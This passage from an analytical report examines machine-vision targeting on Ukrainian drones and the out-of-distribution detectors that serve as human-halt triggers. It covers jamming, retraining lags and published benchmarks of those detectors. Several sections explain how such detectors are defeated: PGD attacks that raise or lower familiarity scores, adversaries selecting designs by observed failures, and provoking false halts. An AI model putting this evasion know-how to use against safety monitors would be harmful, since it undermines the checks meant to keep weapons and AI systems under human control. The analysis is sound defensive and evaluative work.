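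Some models recognise signals instead of pictures, and an opponent can evade them by moving to a new frequency. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on 38 interviews and reports that small attack drones in Ukraine mostly used two radio bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A receiver built for the two old bands does not pick up a drone transmitting at 400 megahertz, so the model gets no signal to classify.

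An opponent can also imitate a familiar signal. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) trained a network to recognise small drones at the Ukrainian front by their sound. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, they list sound mimicry among the tactics that could cause missed detections or false alarms. A loudspeaker playing a good recording of a drone is a decoy for a microphone, so the earlier limit on detecting decoys applies to it.

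### Why recognition moved onto the drone

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels in open air. The strength of the jamming at the drone, relative to the operator's signal, is therefore

$$\frac{J}{S}=\frac{P_J}{P_O}\left(\frac{d_O}{d_J}\right)^2,$$

where $P_J$ and $P_O$ are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and $d_J$ and $d_O$ are their distances from the drone. If both transmit with equal power, the operator is 10 kilometres away and the jammer 500 metres away, the jamming is 400 times as strong as the operator's signal. A jammer beside the target thus tends to cut the link during the last part of the approach, when the operator most needs it.

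According to Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Ukraine lost 90% of the drones it flew between the start of the full-scale invasion and July 2022, mainly to electronic warfare, and a quadcopter lasted three flights on average.

Machine vision was one answer to jamming. The operator marks a target on the screen, the software stores its image, and the drone keeps following it after the link fails. Both sides have worked on this since at least mid-2023, Ukraine in order to get around Russian jamming, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War (Stepanenko, 2025). Early results were poor. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning aside at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. A Ukrainian developer said in May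 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. If the link fails farther away than that, the operator has no chance to mark the target.

The technology has since advanced. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* listed greater autonomy, as a way to avoid jamming, among the innovations that had reversed Russian gains. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in October that a Russian Molniya drone had killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. An analysis of the wreckage found that the drone had chosen the target itself.

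Jamming makes visual deception more valuable. Once the video link is lost, a decoy or dazzle paint has to fool only the software, and no longer an operator watching the video as well.

Jamming can also disable a halt trigger, because a drone without a link cannot ask a human to authorise the attack again. Designers must decide in advance whether a drone that has lost its link should abandon the attack or continue when the detector raises a flag. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can save a target by combining a jammer with anything that looks strange to the detector. If it continues, the detector has no effect during the part of the flight that nobody is supervising. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids this problem, because no jammer can reach the video and commands in the cable, so an operator can still answer the flag.

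### The Excalibur shell

The most often cited example of a weapon losing effectiveness in Ukraine is the Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell guided by GPS. It does not recognise targets, so its history is relevant to how quickly countermeasures develop but not to the weaknesses of vision models.

Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, reported that the shell's "efficiency rate hitting targets" fell from 70% when Ukraine first used it to 6% six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their electronic warfare. The phrase seems to mean the share of shells that hit, but Patt gave no dates, number of shells or definition of a hit. A footnote credits the figures to Watling.

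Two months later, The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the decline was slower. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, and the rate fell below 10% "over the next several months". These rates came from observers watching the shells land. Crews fired far fewer shells in the later period, and observers did not see many of them land, so the final rate is uncertain. If observers had seen 20 late shells land and one of them hit, the estimate would be 5%, but the result would also be consistent with a true rate of nearly 25%.

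Jamming made the shell ineffective in both accounts, but they differ on how long that took. They may cover different periods or parts of the front. Six weeks is best read as the fast end of the range.

According to the Post, Ukraine first used the JDAM, a GPS guidance kit for bombs dropped from aircraft, in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming was making the bombs miss by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. The United States and the manufacturers responded in May with a more resistant version. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it stayed above 60% for much of the year.

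### How long an advantage lasts

Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former prime minister of Ukraine, has proposed measuring military performance by the interval between a new capability's arrival at the front and an effective enemy countermeasure (*Winning Time*, 2026). His earlier paper, *Time Domain* (2026), collects several estimates of this interval. Honcharuk also chairs the board of a drone company and advocates fast-adapting units, so he has an interest in showing that the interval is short.

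In early summer 2026, nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones got through Ukrainian air defences, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). By early December, the Ukrainian General Staff reported an interception rate of 77.4%.

| What was timed | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak efficiency of a new weapon | about 2 weeks | Patt, 2024, crediting Watling; method not given |
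| Use of a radio before reprogramming or replacement | about 3 months | Patt, 2024; method not given |
| JDAM before jamming reduced its hit rate | weeks | The Washington Post, from Ukrainian assessments |
| New system before an effective countermeasure | sometimes weeks | Honcharuk, May 2026, citing a 2025 publication |
| Major changes to long-range drones | every 4 to 6 weeks | Molloy, 2026, interview study |
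| Partial answer to jet-powered drones | a few months | Muchitsch, December 2026, from official figures |

These estimates measure different things. Molloy's four to six weeks is how often engineers modify their own drones, which they might do even without a new enemy countermeasure. Patt's two weeks is the time before a weapon's performance starts to fall, and the weapon may still be worth using after that. The official interception rate depends on what the General Staff counts as an interception. None of the estimates covers paint, nets or decoys, so applying them to visual countermeasures requires a guess about how similar the two cases are.

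### From a new countermeasure to a new model

The retraining lag covers six steps: notice the countermeasure, collect examples, label them, retrain the model, test it, and install it on the weapons.

Noticing a new countermeasure can take the longest, because a failed attack has many possible causes. A drone that fails to recognize a painted truck may have a bad camera, a weak link or an unlucky angle. Even when an OOD detector's flags come too late to help a particular attack, a sudden rise in flags on one road can show engineers where to look. If the detector misses the countermeasure, engineers have to find it by reviewing recordings.

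Ukraine has an unusual amount of potential training data. Its front-line unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, and engineers add new training data daily, according to Defence Ministry statements in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (October 2026). But a new countermeasure appears in few of these streams at first. If one stream in a thousand shows a truck with a new pattern, a month yields about 50 such streams, and the frames within each are nearly identical. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on half a million hours of footage from the war, but archived footage cannot show patterns that the Russians have not yet painted. Generated training images could fill part of the gap once someone can describe the new pattern to an image editor.

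People have to label the data. Vilhurin and colleagues' data set has more than 300,000 nine-second sound recordings, all labelled by hand. The smaller training set, which represented an early stage of development, had only 441 recordings that contained a small drone, or little more than an hour of sound.

Retraining an existing model on new examples may take only hours or days of computing. Testing takes longer if engineers also check that the new model still recognises everything the old one did. In 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, where companies can train and test models on data close to real conditions. Its Iron Range, where manufacturers try out equipment with military experts, hosted more than 550 tests in its first year.

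An army then has to install the model on drones that may already be in crates near the front. Honcharuk cites a 2024 publication for the claim that Ukraine updates drone software every two weeks, though that figure covers all kinds of software. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had about 50% efficiency, while units that depended on companies struggled to reach 20%, though the two groups may differ in other ways too. Patt also said that a Pentagon process for approving new software can take months or even years.

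None of these figures measures the retraining lag of a recognition model. Avengers, the Ukrainian software that searches drone video for military equipment, could identify about 70% of that equipment in 2025, but the ministry's figure does not measure how quickly the share recovers after the Russians adopt a new countermeasure. The table gives two invented schedules.

| Step | Slow schedule (days) | Fast schedule (days) |
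|---|---|---|
| Notice | 15 | 3 |
| Collect | 15 | 3 |
| Label | 7 | 2 |
| Retrain | 3 | 1 |
| Test | 10 | 2 |
| Field | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 14 |

Faster computers could cut at most the three days of retraining from the slow schedule. An army that wants to save more time has to change how its units report failures, share video and install updates.

### The lag model

Suppose the enemy changes method every $T$ days, each method is new to the model, and the defender fields a retrained model $L$ days after each change. The model is then out of date for the first $L$ days of every period, or for the whole period if the update arrives too late:

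$$\text{share of time out of date}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{L}{T}\right).$$

If $T=42$, the six weeks in Patt's account of the Excalibur, the model is out of date for a third of the time on the fast schedule ($L=14$). On the slow schedule ($L=60$) it is always out of date, because each update arrives 60 days after the enemy adopts the method it was trained on and 18 days after the enemy drops that method.

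Suppose the model recognises 90% of targets when it is up to date and 40% when it is not. Average recognition is then

$$90\%-50\%\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{L}{T}\right),$$

which comes to 73% with the fast schedule and 40% with the slow one. Cutting the lag from 60 days to 45 gains nothing, because every update still arrives too late. Cutting it from 42 days to 28 raises the average from 40% to 57%. The enemy can also undo a defender's progress by changing faster. If $T$ falls from 42 days to 21, the army with the 14-day lag finds its model out of date for two thirds of the time instead of one third.

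Real opponents do not change their countermeasures on a fixed schedule. If changes come at random, at a constant average rate of one every $T$ days, the share of time the defender is out of date becomes $1-e^{-L/T}$, which is 28% for $L=14$ and 76% for $L=60$. The slower defender is no longer always out of date, because some gaps between changes last longer than 60 days.

The JDAM shows that an outdated system can still be useful. The improved kit took about two months to arrive, and the low point in July came roughly two months after that. By the simple formula, the kit should have been out of date for nearly the whole year, but most bombs still hit for much of it. The harm from a long lag depends on how badly the old model performs against the new method, and the enemy tries to influence that too.

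### The detector becomes outdated too

An OOD detector needs no examples of a new method, so it can be used in the first $L$ days after the enemy changes methods. But its published detection rate may not hold during that time, because engineers measured it on methods they already knew, and the enemy may have chosen the new one because it got past the detector. Testing on data from a later period than the training data can show how fast the rate falls.

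Validation results go out of date even when no opponent is trying to defeat the system. Vilhurin and colleagues collected training sounds away from combat, tuned their system on recordings from winter, and tested it on recordings from combat zones in spring. The drones sounded much the same in both seasons, but the background noise near the front changed so much that the features of their original network almost completely separated winter recordings from spring ones. A familiarity score computed from such features could therefore fall in spring even if no new drone had appeared.

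Retraining then creates another problem because it changes what the detector treats as familiar. A Mahalanobis score with a single feature, how boldly a vehicle is patterned, illustrates this. Plain military trucks average 0 with a variance of 1, so a detector that passes 95% of them accepts values between about −2 and 2. Striped trucks average 5 with the same variance, and a civilian van with a large logo has a value of 3, so the detector flags the van and nearly all the striped trucks.

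Engineers now retrain the model on equal numbers of plain and striped trucks, all labelled "military truck". The average of the class moves to 2.5 and its variance rises to

$$1+2.5^2=7.25.$$

To pass 95% of these trucks, the detector must accept values from about −1.6 to 6.6, so the van now passes too. The van's squared distance from the average, divided by the variance, is $0.5^2/7.25=0.03$, compared with $2.5^2/7.25=0.86$ for a typical plain or striped truck. The detector scores the van as more familiar than a typical truck because the average lies between the two kinds, where there are few military trucks.

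If the engineers give striped trucks their own class, the van's squared distance from the nearest average is $(5-3)^2=4$. This is just above the threshold of 3.84, so the detector flags the van again. Real networks use hundreds of features, which retraining also changes, and one of them may separate vans from trucks better. But an update meant to stop the model from missing striped trucks can also stop the detector from flagging civilian vehicles. After every update, the engineers have to recompute the detector's averages, variances and threshold, then test it again on civilian vehicles. This testing adds to $L$, but skipping it means fielding a detector with unknown error rates.

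### Where countermeasures change slowly

Some advantages have lasted far longer than six weeks. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, first documented fibre-optic attack drones at the front on 7 March 2024. More than two years later, Molloy found that only physical means, such as shotguns, could stop them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that the cables have severely limited the effect of electronic warfare on drones. Ukraine first received GBU-39 bombs in November 2023, and according to the Post, nearly 90% of those it dropped hit their targets despite the jamming, although the Ukrainian assessments ran only to April 2024. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, September 2026) describes Russia's faster jet-powered drones as a response to a defence that had taken three years to build.

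Weapons that fail quickly also make better stories than weapons that go on working, so the published cases probably exaggerate the usual pace.

The work needed to change a countermeasure affects how often it changes. RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* explains that programmable radios can perform many different jamming tasks and that algorithms can generate tailored jamming signals in large numbers. By contrast, changing a thermal cover means designing, making and distributing a new one. Paint takes less work, but crews still have to repaint each truck. In the cases described earlier, tyres appeared on Russian bombers in 2023 and stripes on Russian trucks in 2026, and Russia was still flying the same two main types of decoy drone two years after journalists reported them. Smaller changes may have gone unrecorded, but these cases don't suggest that a new visual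 method appears every six weeks.

New methods also spread unevenly. Molloy reports that drones' wider range of frequencies left gaps in jamming along the front, because covering that range takes many more jammers. A drone may therefore meet a new countermeasure in one sector and none in the next. Honcharuk adds that a slower side can compensate with greater numbers, as Russia does, and an army with enough trucks may accept losing some instead of disguising them all.

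Let $s$ be the share of targets that carry the enemy's current countermeasure, and $r$ the share of changes that bring back a method already in the training data. If neither depends on the timing, the share of encounters with a countermeasure that the model has not learned is roughly

$$s\,(1-r)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{L}{T}\right).$$

With $s=30\%$ and $r=50\%$, the slow defender meets an unlearned countermeasure in 15% of encounters and the fast one in 5%. Those encounters may be disproportionately important, because a commander with a few new covers will put them on the air defence launchers before the supply trucks. The defender benefits from reuse only if engineers keep old examples in the training data. If they replace pictures of netted trucks with pictures of striped ones, the enemy can use nets effectively again.

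## What tests on natural shift predict about engineered shift

Testing the same detectors on both natural and engineered shift can show whether a detector's score on natural shift predicts how well it will handle a new countermeasure. Several research groups have measured this using adversarial images, which a computer alters slightly to fool a network. These images are very different from physical camouflage, such as paint on a truck.

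### The same detectors on five kinds of shift

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called BROAD, which uses ImageNet's thousand classes as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images include photographs of new classes, photographs degraded by heavy blur, noise, snow or brightness, images made by generative models, photographs showing two known classes at once, and adversarial images. They tested 17 existing detectors on two networks: a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which is a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another.

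The adversarial images came from PGD and AutoAttack, two standard methods for making a classifier give the wrong label. No pixel value could change by more than 5% of its full range. Both methods targeted only the classifier, so the results apply to an opponent who does not know about the detector or does not try to evade it.

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for five of the detectors on the vision transformer and for a combined detector that the researchers built. The ViM detector combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions in which the training data vary.

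| Detector | New classes | Corruptions | Adversarial images | Two classes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.6 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 71.9 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 83.8 | 59.7 | 71.3 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 79.8 | 56.9 | 68.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 95.6 | 85.6 | 26.1 |
| Combined detector | 95.0 | 92.8 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

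ViM ranked second of the 17 on new classes and fifteenth on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis score averaged over all layers ranked thirteenth on new classes, first on both corruptions and adversarial images, and last on photographs with two known classes.

The adversarial column is an average of four sets of images, one of which was much harder than the rest. In that set, PGD attacked the transformer directly. The transformer labelled fewer than 1% of the images correctly, and ViM's AUROC was 26.7%. A figure below 50% means the detector usually scored the altered images as *more* familiar than untouched ones. Ten of the 17 detectors scored 35% or lower on this set, probably because a successful attack makes the network very confident in a wrong class, and a score computed from the logits rises with that confidence. Reversing the detection rule would not fix this, because the detector would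 then accept new classes.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues partly addressed the problem by combining eight detectors. They recorded the scores that the detectors gave to familiar images, fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to those scores, and flagged any image whose combination of scores was unusual. An image with very high confidence and odd features would be flagged, even if neither score alone was unusual enough to flag. The combined detector averaged 84.4% over the five kinds of shift, against 77.6% for the best single detector. But nobody attacked the combined detector itself. The researchers accept that attacks aimed at a detector typically go undetected, and argue that a detector is still useful because it forces attackers to design attacks that evade it.

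### Do the rankings agree?

Someone choosing a detector from natural tests alone would want the best one there to do well against an enemy too. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of detectors and $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s ranks in the two tests. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. ViM's ranks of 2 and 15 contribute $13^2=169$ to the sum. For new classes and adversarial images on the transformer, the sum over all 17 detectors is 936, so $\rho=1-5616/4896=-0.15$.

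The correlations below come from applying the formula to the averages Guille-Escuret and colleagues published for the 17 existing detectors. Their paper does not report these correlations.

| Rankings compared | Transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| New classes and adversarial images | −0.15 | +0.32 |
| Corruptions and adversarial images | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| Corruptions and adversarial images, errors only | +0.50 | +0.28 |

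The last row is closer to what a halt trigger needs. It ranks detectors by how well they distinguish changed images that the network misclassifies from clean images that it classifies correctly.

Seventeen detectors are too few to settle the question. Even if they were unrelated to one another, a correlation would have to be about 0.48 or more, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level. Only the +0.50 clearly is, and it is one of six correlations. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.15 runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.4. The detectors are also closely related. Three are versions of the Mahalanobis score, and energy and a later detector called ASH have identical averages on the transformer.

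In the ResNet-50 results, the correlation between new classes and adversarial images is +0.32 with all three data sets of new classes, −0.08 without ImageNet-O, and +0.47 with ImageNet-O alone. ImageNet-O's makers kept photographs of new classes that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of its own classes. A test may therefore better predict performance under attack if its images were selected because they fooled a model, though this too rests on 17 detectors.

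*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026), a newer comparison, shows the same large drops. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ViM scored 94.3% on ordinary unfamiliar data sets, the best of the 12 methods compared, but 37.6% on adversarial images. SCOPED, which uses an image-generating model to judge familiarity, had the highest adversarial score, 78.7%, but scored only 47.9% on the ordinary sets, so anyone selecting by those sets would have rejected it. Across the ten methods that predate the paper's own, the rank correlation between ordinary and adversarial scores is 0.00. Across nine methods on CIFAR-10, the set of ten everyday categories used in earlier examples, it is −0.27.

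Their CIFAR-10 results also weaken the one encouraging result from BROAD. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods on corruptions has a correlation of −0.63 with the ranking on adversarial images, compared with +0.48 for BROAD's transformer. With nine methods, even −0.63 could be chance, but a correlation that changes sign between two studies is not a sound basis for buying a detector.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

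An opponent who knows about the detector can attack its score directly. PGD, short for projected gradient descent, does this in small steps:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x S(x_t)\big).$$

At each step, the program works out whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the familiarity score $S$. It moves each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the score, then limits the value's total change to $\varepsilon$. This makes the detector miss an unfamiliar image. Replacing the plus sign with a minus makes the same procedure lower a familiar image's score until the detector flags it.

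The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon=8/255$ means that no value changes by more than 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. People generally see no difference in what the picture shows. Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. Suppose that moving any one value by one step raises the negative energy by 0.0005. Moving all of them by 8 steps then raises it by $3072\times8\times0.0005=12.3$. The unfamiliar vehicle in the first worked example needed a rise of only 3 to pass. This calculation is a simplification, because real networks do not respond linearly.

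Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, applied such attacks to a wide range of detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. On unaltered images, the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer had an AUROC of 99.5%. Changing each pixel of the unfamiliar images by up to 8/255 to make them look familiar cut this to 49.5%, and altering the familiar images to make them look unfamiliar cut it to 13.6%. Both attacks together cut it to 0.0%, so the detector almost always rated an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one. Maximum softmax probability on the same network fell from 97.5% to 17.2% with the unfamiliar images altered, 44.8% with the familiar images altered, and 0.2% with both altered.

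These figures matter particularly for the Mahalanobis score. It does comparatively well when an attack targets the classifier, but that advantage helps little against an opponent who attacks the distance itself. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors on attacks against the classifier. Eleven fell below 50% under PGD on CIFAR-10, and the two best, at 84.5% and 82.7%, both used Mahalanobis distances. BROAD gave similar results.

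Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested a defence called OSAD, which its developers had evaluated by attacking the classifier. Its detector scored 81.3% under that easier test, but only 54.4% under an attack on the detector itself. BROAD's adversarial scores therefore probably overstate how robust most of its detectors are to attack.

### What the best recent defence achieves

Stoica and colleagues propose ROSS, a defence that works on an already trained network. It makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, computes an ordinary familiarity score for each, and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that grows as the 25 scores come closer together. The idea is that noise changes the score of a familiar image much less than that of an unfamiliar one.

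The version that performs best against the largest attacks on CIFAR-10 uses fDBD, which scores an image by its estimated distance from the boundaries between classes. The table compares its AUROC with that of plain maximum softmax probability, averaged over six unfamiliar data sets.

| Largest change per pixel value | Softmax, unfamiliar scores raised | Softmax, familiar scores lowered | ROSS, unfamiliar scores raised | ROSS, familiar scores lowered |
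|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| 4/255 | 25.1 | 48.7 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| 8/255 | 3.8 | 27.9 | 58.8 | 59.1 |

Without an attack, this version of ROSS scores 86.6%. Stoica and colleagues give no unattacked figure for plain softmax, but a version that takes the median over noisy copies reaches 84.3%. The gap of about two points on unaltered images does not predict the gap of 55 points under the strongest attack. ROSS's 58.8% under that attack is still not much better than guessing. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts 82% of unfamiliar ones.

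One of the paper's side experiments gives the most direct evidence on natural tests. It varied only the amount of noise that ROSS adds. The underlying score this time was GEN, which is related to maximum softmax but uses all the class probabilities. The attacks raised the scores of unfamiliar images.

| Noise added by ROSS | AUROC without attack | AUROC at 2/255 | AUROC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
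| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 50.5 |

An engineer who tuned the noise on unaltered images would choose 0.025, the setting that fails worst under the strong attack. The ranking of the first three rows without an attack is the reverse of their ranking at 8/255. The fourth setting, however, performs poorly in every condition, and the first three are nearly equal against the weakest attack. Still, this reversal is harder to dismiss than a correlation across 17 different detectors, because it comes from the same method on the same network.

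The attacks in both tables targeted the underlying score, not ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues tried one attack designed for ROSS, at 4/255 and with five noisy copies, and it was about three points weaker than the standard attack. This result offers some reassurance, but Lorenz and colleagues remark that attackers have often broken new defences soon after publication.

### Training on attacked images

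A more expensive defence is to show the network attacked images during training. Chen and colleagues, who distinguished attacks on familiar images from attacks on unfamiliar ones, did this with a method called ALOE. In simplified form, it looks for network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\theta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\Big[\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,u;\theta)\Big].$$

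Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $\delta$ is the worst small change that the training program can find. The network should give familiar images the right label $y$ despite that change, and give unfamiliar ones $u$, an equal probability for every class. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals.

Chen and colleagues had worked with changes of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE for changes of 8/255, but with the softmax score it still fell from 84.3% to 53.8% when they altered unfamiliar images by that much to raise their scores. Their own method, ATD, trains a separate network to tell familiar from unfamiliar images, using features from a classifier already hardened against attacks. A second network generates unfamiliar features as extra training examples. ATD scored 94.3% on unaltered images, 86.2% under the same attack, and 69.3% when both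 familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked.

These results are well above those of ROSS, although the unfamiliar data sets differ, so the two cannot be compared directly. Retraining a network seems to protect it more than adding to a finished one, but it also requires real unfamiliar images to train on. ATD and ALOE used photographs of food in these tests. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE helps only if such images closely resemble the unfamiliar ones that come later, which they say is rare. To meet that condition, a weapon would need training pictures of something like the enemy's next cover before the enemy used it.

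Resistance to one attack may not carry over to another, either. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) trained a detector on images altered by a single attack method. It kept an AUROC of about 95% against several other attacks, compared with 80% to 92% for ATD. This is encouraging, but the tests used standard attacks on classifiers, the kind that OSAD also withstood. Doubling the permitted change from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the AUROC by only seven points but roughly doubled the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

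### From pixels to vehicles

These experiments give the attacker complete access to the network, which a real enemy seldom has. They also limit how much the attacker can change an object's appearance, although every real enemy is free to change it a great deal.

Limited access makes attacks weaker. In BROAD, ViM's AUROC on the transformer was 26.7% for PGD images made with the transformer itself and 61.4% for PGD images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 images barely fooled the transformer, whose accuracy fell only from 85% to 77%. With AutoAttack, however, ViM scored about 70% whichever network the attackers used. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD with images computed against seven other detectors, altering both familiar and unfamiliar images. ATD's AUROC stayed between 86.5% and 92.8%, far above its 69.3% under direct attack. They used a one-step method because such attacks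 tend to transfer better between networks.

Stoica and colleagues also tried attacks that do not use the network's internal workings. Changes of up to 8/255 did not reliably defeat ROSS, and successful attacks needed much larger ones. That counts as a good result under laboratory rules, which forbid larger changes, but a crew using nets and paint is not bound by those limits.

Larger changes can also be easier to detect. Lorenz and colleagues included an attack that altered a single patch of 8 × 8 pixels, one sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 picture, by any amount, leaving it plainly visible. The 16 detectors scored between 56% and 76% against the patch, and 14 of them did better than they had against the invisible PGD changes. Maximum softmax, for example, rose from 44% to 75%. But the patch was designed only to fool the classifier, so an opponent who also optimised it to evade the detectors would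 presumably do better. The patch also existed only in the image file, and distance might weaken a printed version as it did RAND's patterns.

Researchers have so far studied OOD detectors and physical camouflage separately. The studies of attacked detectors above used digitally altered photographs of animals, household objects and the like, and the experiments on camouflaged vehicles included no OOD detector. A direct answer would require running a detector on images of real covers and decoys filmed from a moving drone. Until someone publishes such a test, any figure for a detector's performance against a painted truck is an extrapolation.

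### What natural tests can still tell

Natural tests measure how a detector behaves when nobody is interfering, which matters in any war. In BROAD's error tests, the transformer still labelled 76% of photographs correctly after they were made much brighter. Maximum softmax separated all the brightened images from normal ones with an AUROC of only 63%, but it separated the brightened images that the transformer got wrong from normal ones that it got right with an AUROC of 92%. It is therefore a poor detector of brightness but a rather good halt trigger, because it tends not to flag images that the network labels correctly. This matters because operators would soon switch off a detector that halted their weapon in every bright field.

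Kozyra and Reinert build this goal into the detector. Let $p$ be the density of the training data, $q$ the density of the data in use, and $f$ an output of the model, such as the probability of the class it chose. The average of their score over the new data is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\nabla f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big].$$

The first factor in the score describes which changes to an image affect the model's answer, and the second describes how the data have moved. A shift that does not affect the answer adds little to the score, however large it is. In a test on handwritten digits, moving the digits sideways barely changed the model's accuracy or the score, while rotating them lowered the accuracy and raised the score. A detector that uses this score might ignore a truck's new number plate and react to its stripes only if they confuse the model. Ordinary benchmarks, which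 involve no enemy, can test whether it does.

Natural tests may also help forecast some countermeasures. A crew that covers its truck with a net usually uses whatever net was in the depot and knows nothing about the drone's detector. If the choice of cover is unrelated to the detector, the first cover the drone encounters is in effect a random draw, and the detector's average flag rate over many unfamiliar objects is a reasonable guess at how often it will flag that cover. Corruption tests may help too, since smoke resembles fog and a muddy truck resembles a degraded picture of a clean one.

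That argument holds better for stripes and tyres than for decoys and good camouflage. Decoys imitate the real target and good camouflage imitates the woods behind it, so a detector has less difference to find. This is true even when nobody tuned the imitation to a model, as with the nets and branches in Stein and colleagues' photographs.

The forecast also gets worse as the enemy learns, and how fast depends on how much detection rates vary between designs, which an average hides. Suppose two detectors each flag 90% of the images in a natural test. Detector A's rates for individual designs are spread evenly between 80% and 100%. Detector B always flags 90% of designs and never flags the other 10%. The enemy tries several designs at random, observes the results correctly, and keeps the one flagged least often. The table gives the expected rate at which each detector flags the design the enemy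 keeps.

| Designs tried | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | 81% | 12% |

After 20 trials, A works nearly as well as it did in the laboratory, while B is almost useless. A benchmark that published the rate for each kind of object, not just the average, would have shown this difference in advance if its objects had included something like the tenth design.

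ImageNet-O gives a rough idea of what selection alone can do, because nobody altered its photographs. On the ResNet-50 in BROAD, maximum softmax scored 88% on iNaturalist, an ordinary set of plant and animal photographs, and 29% on ImageNet-O. On the transformer, which played no part in choosing the images, its score fell less, from 96% on iNaturalist to 82% on ImageNet-O. An enemy who picks designs by watching one model's failures can therefore defeat that model's detector, but may lose much of the advantage if the defender switches to a different network.

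How much a natural test is worth thus depends on what the enemy knows and can observe:

| Enemy's position | Closest measurement | Value of a natural test score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the software and sees no results | New classes and corruptions | A rough forecast, if the test images resemble the battlefield and the new measure is not an imitation |
| Knows nothing about the software but sees which vehicles survive | ImageNet-O: from 88% to 29% on the model used for selection, from 96% to 82% on another | A forecast for first use, which gets worse with each trial |
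| Has a similar model to experiment on | Attacks transferred to ATD: from 94% to between 87% and 93% | Uncertain, because these attacks allowed only tiny changes |
| Has the model and its detector | Softmax on a transformer: from 97.5% to 17% | Almost none |

The percentages are AUROCs for everyday photographs, so they are a better guide to the order of the rows than to the size of the loss on a battlefield. The grades also assume that the enemy's access to the detector stays the same. A unit that paints its trucks and counts how many survive belongs in the second row. If its army recovers an intact drone and copies the software, engineers can test thousands of designs against the real detector, and the unit's next paint scheme then belongs in the bottom row.

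## How an opponent can provoke false halts

If an attack stops whenever the detector flags a strange-looking vehicle, an enemy has a reason to make its vehicles look strange. Painting a truck in an unfamiliar way then protects it more as the detector gets better at flagging such vehicles.

### A striped truck and a drone that halts

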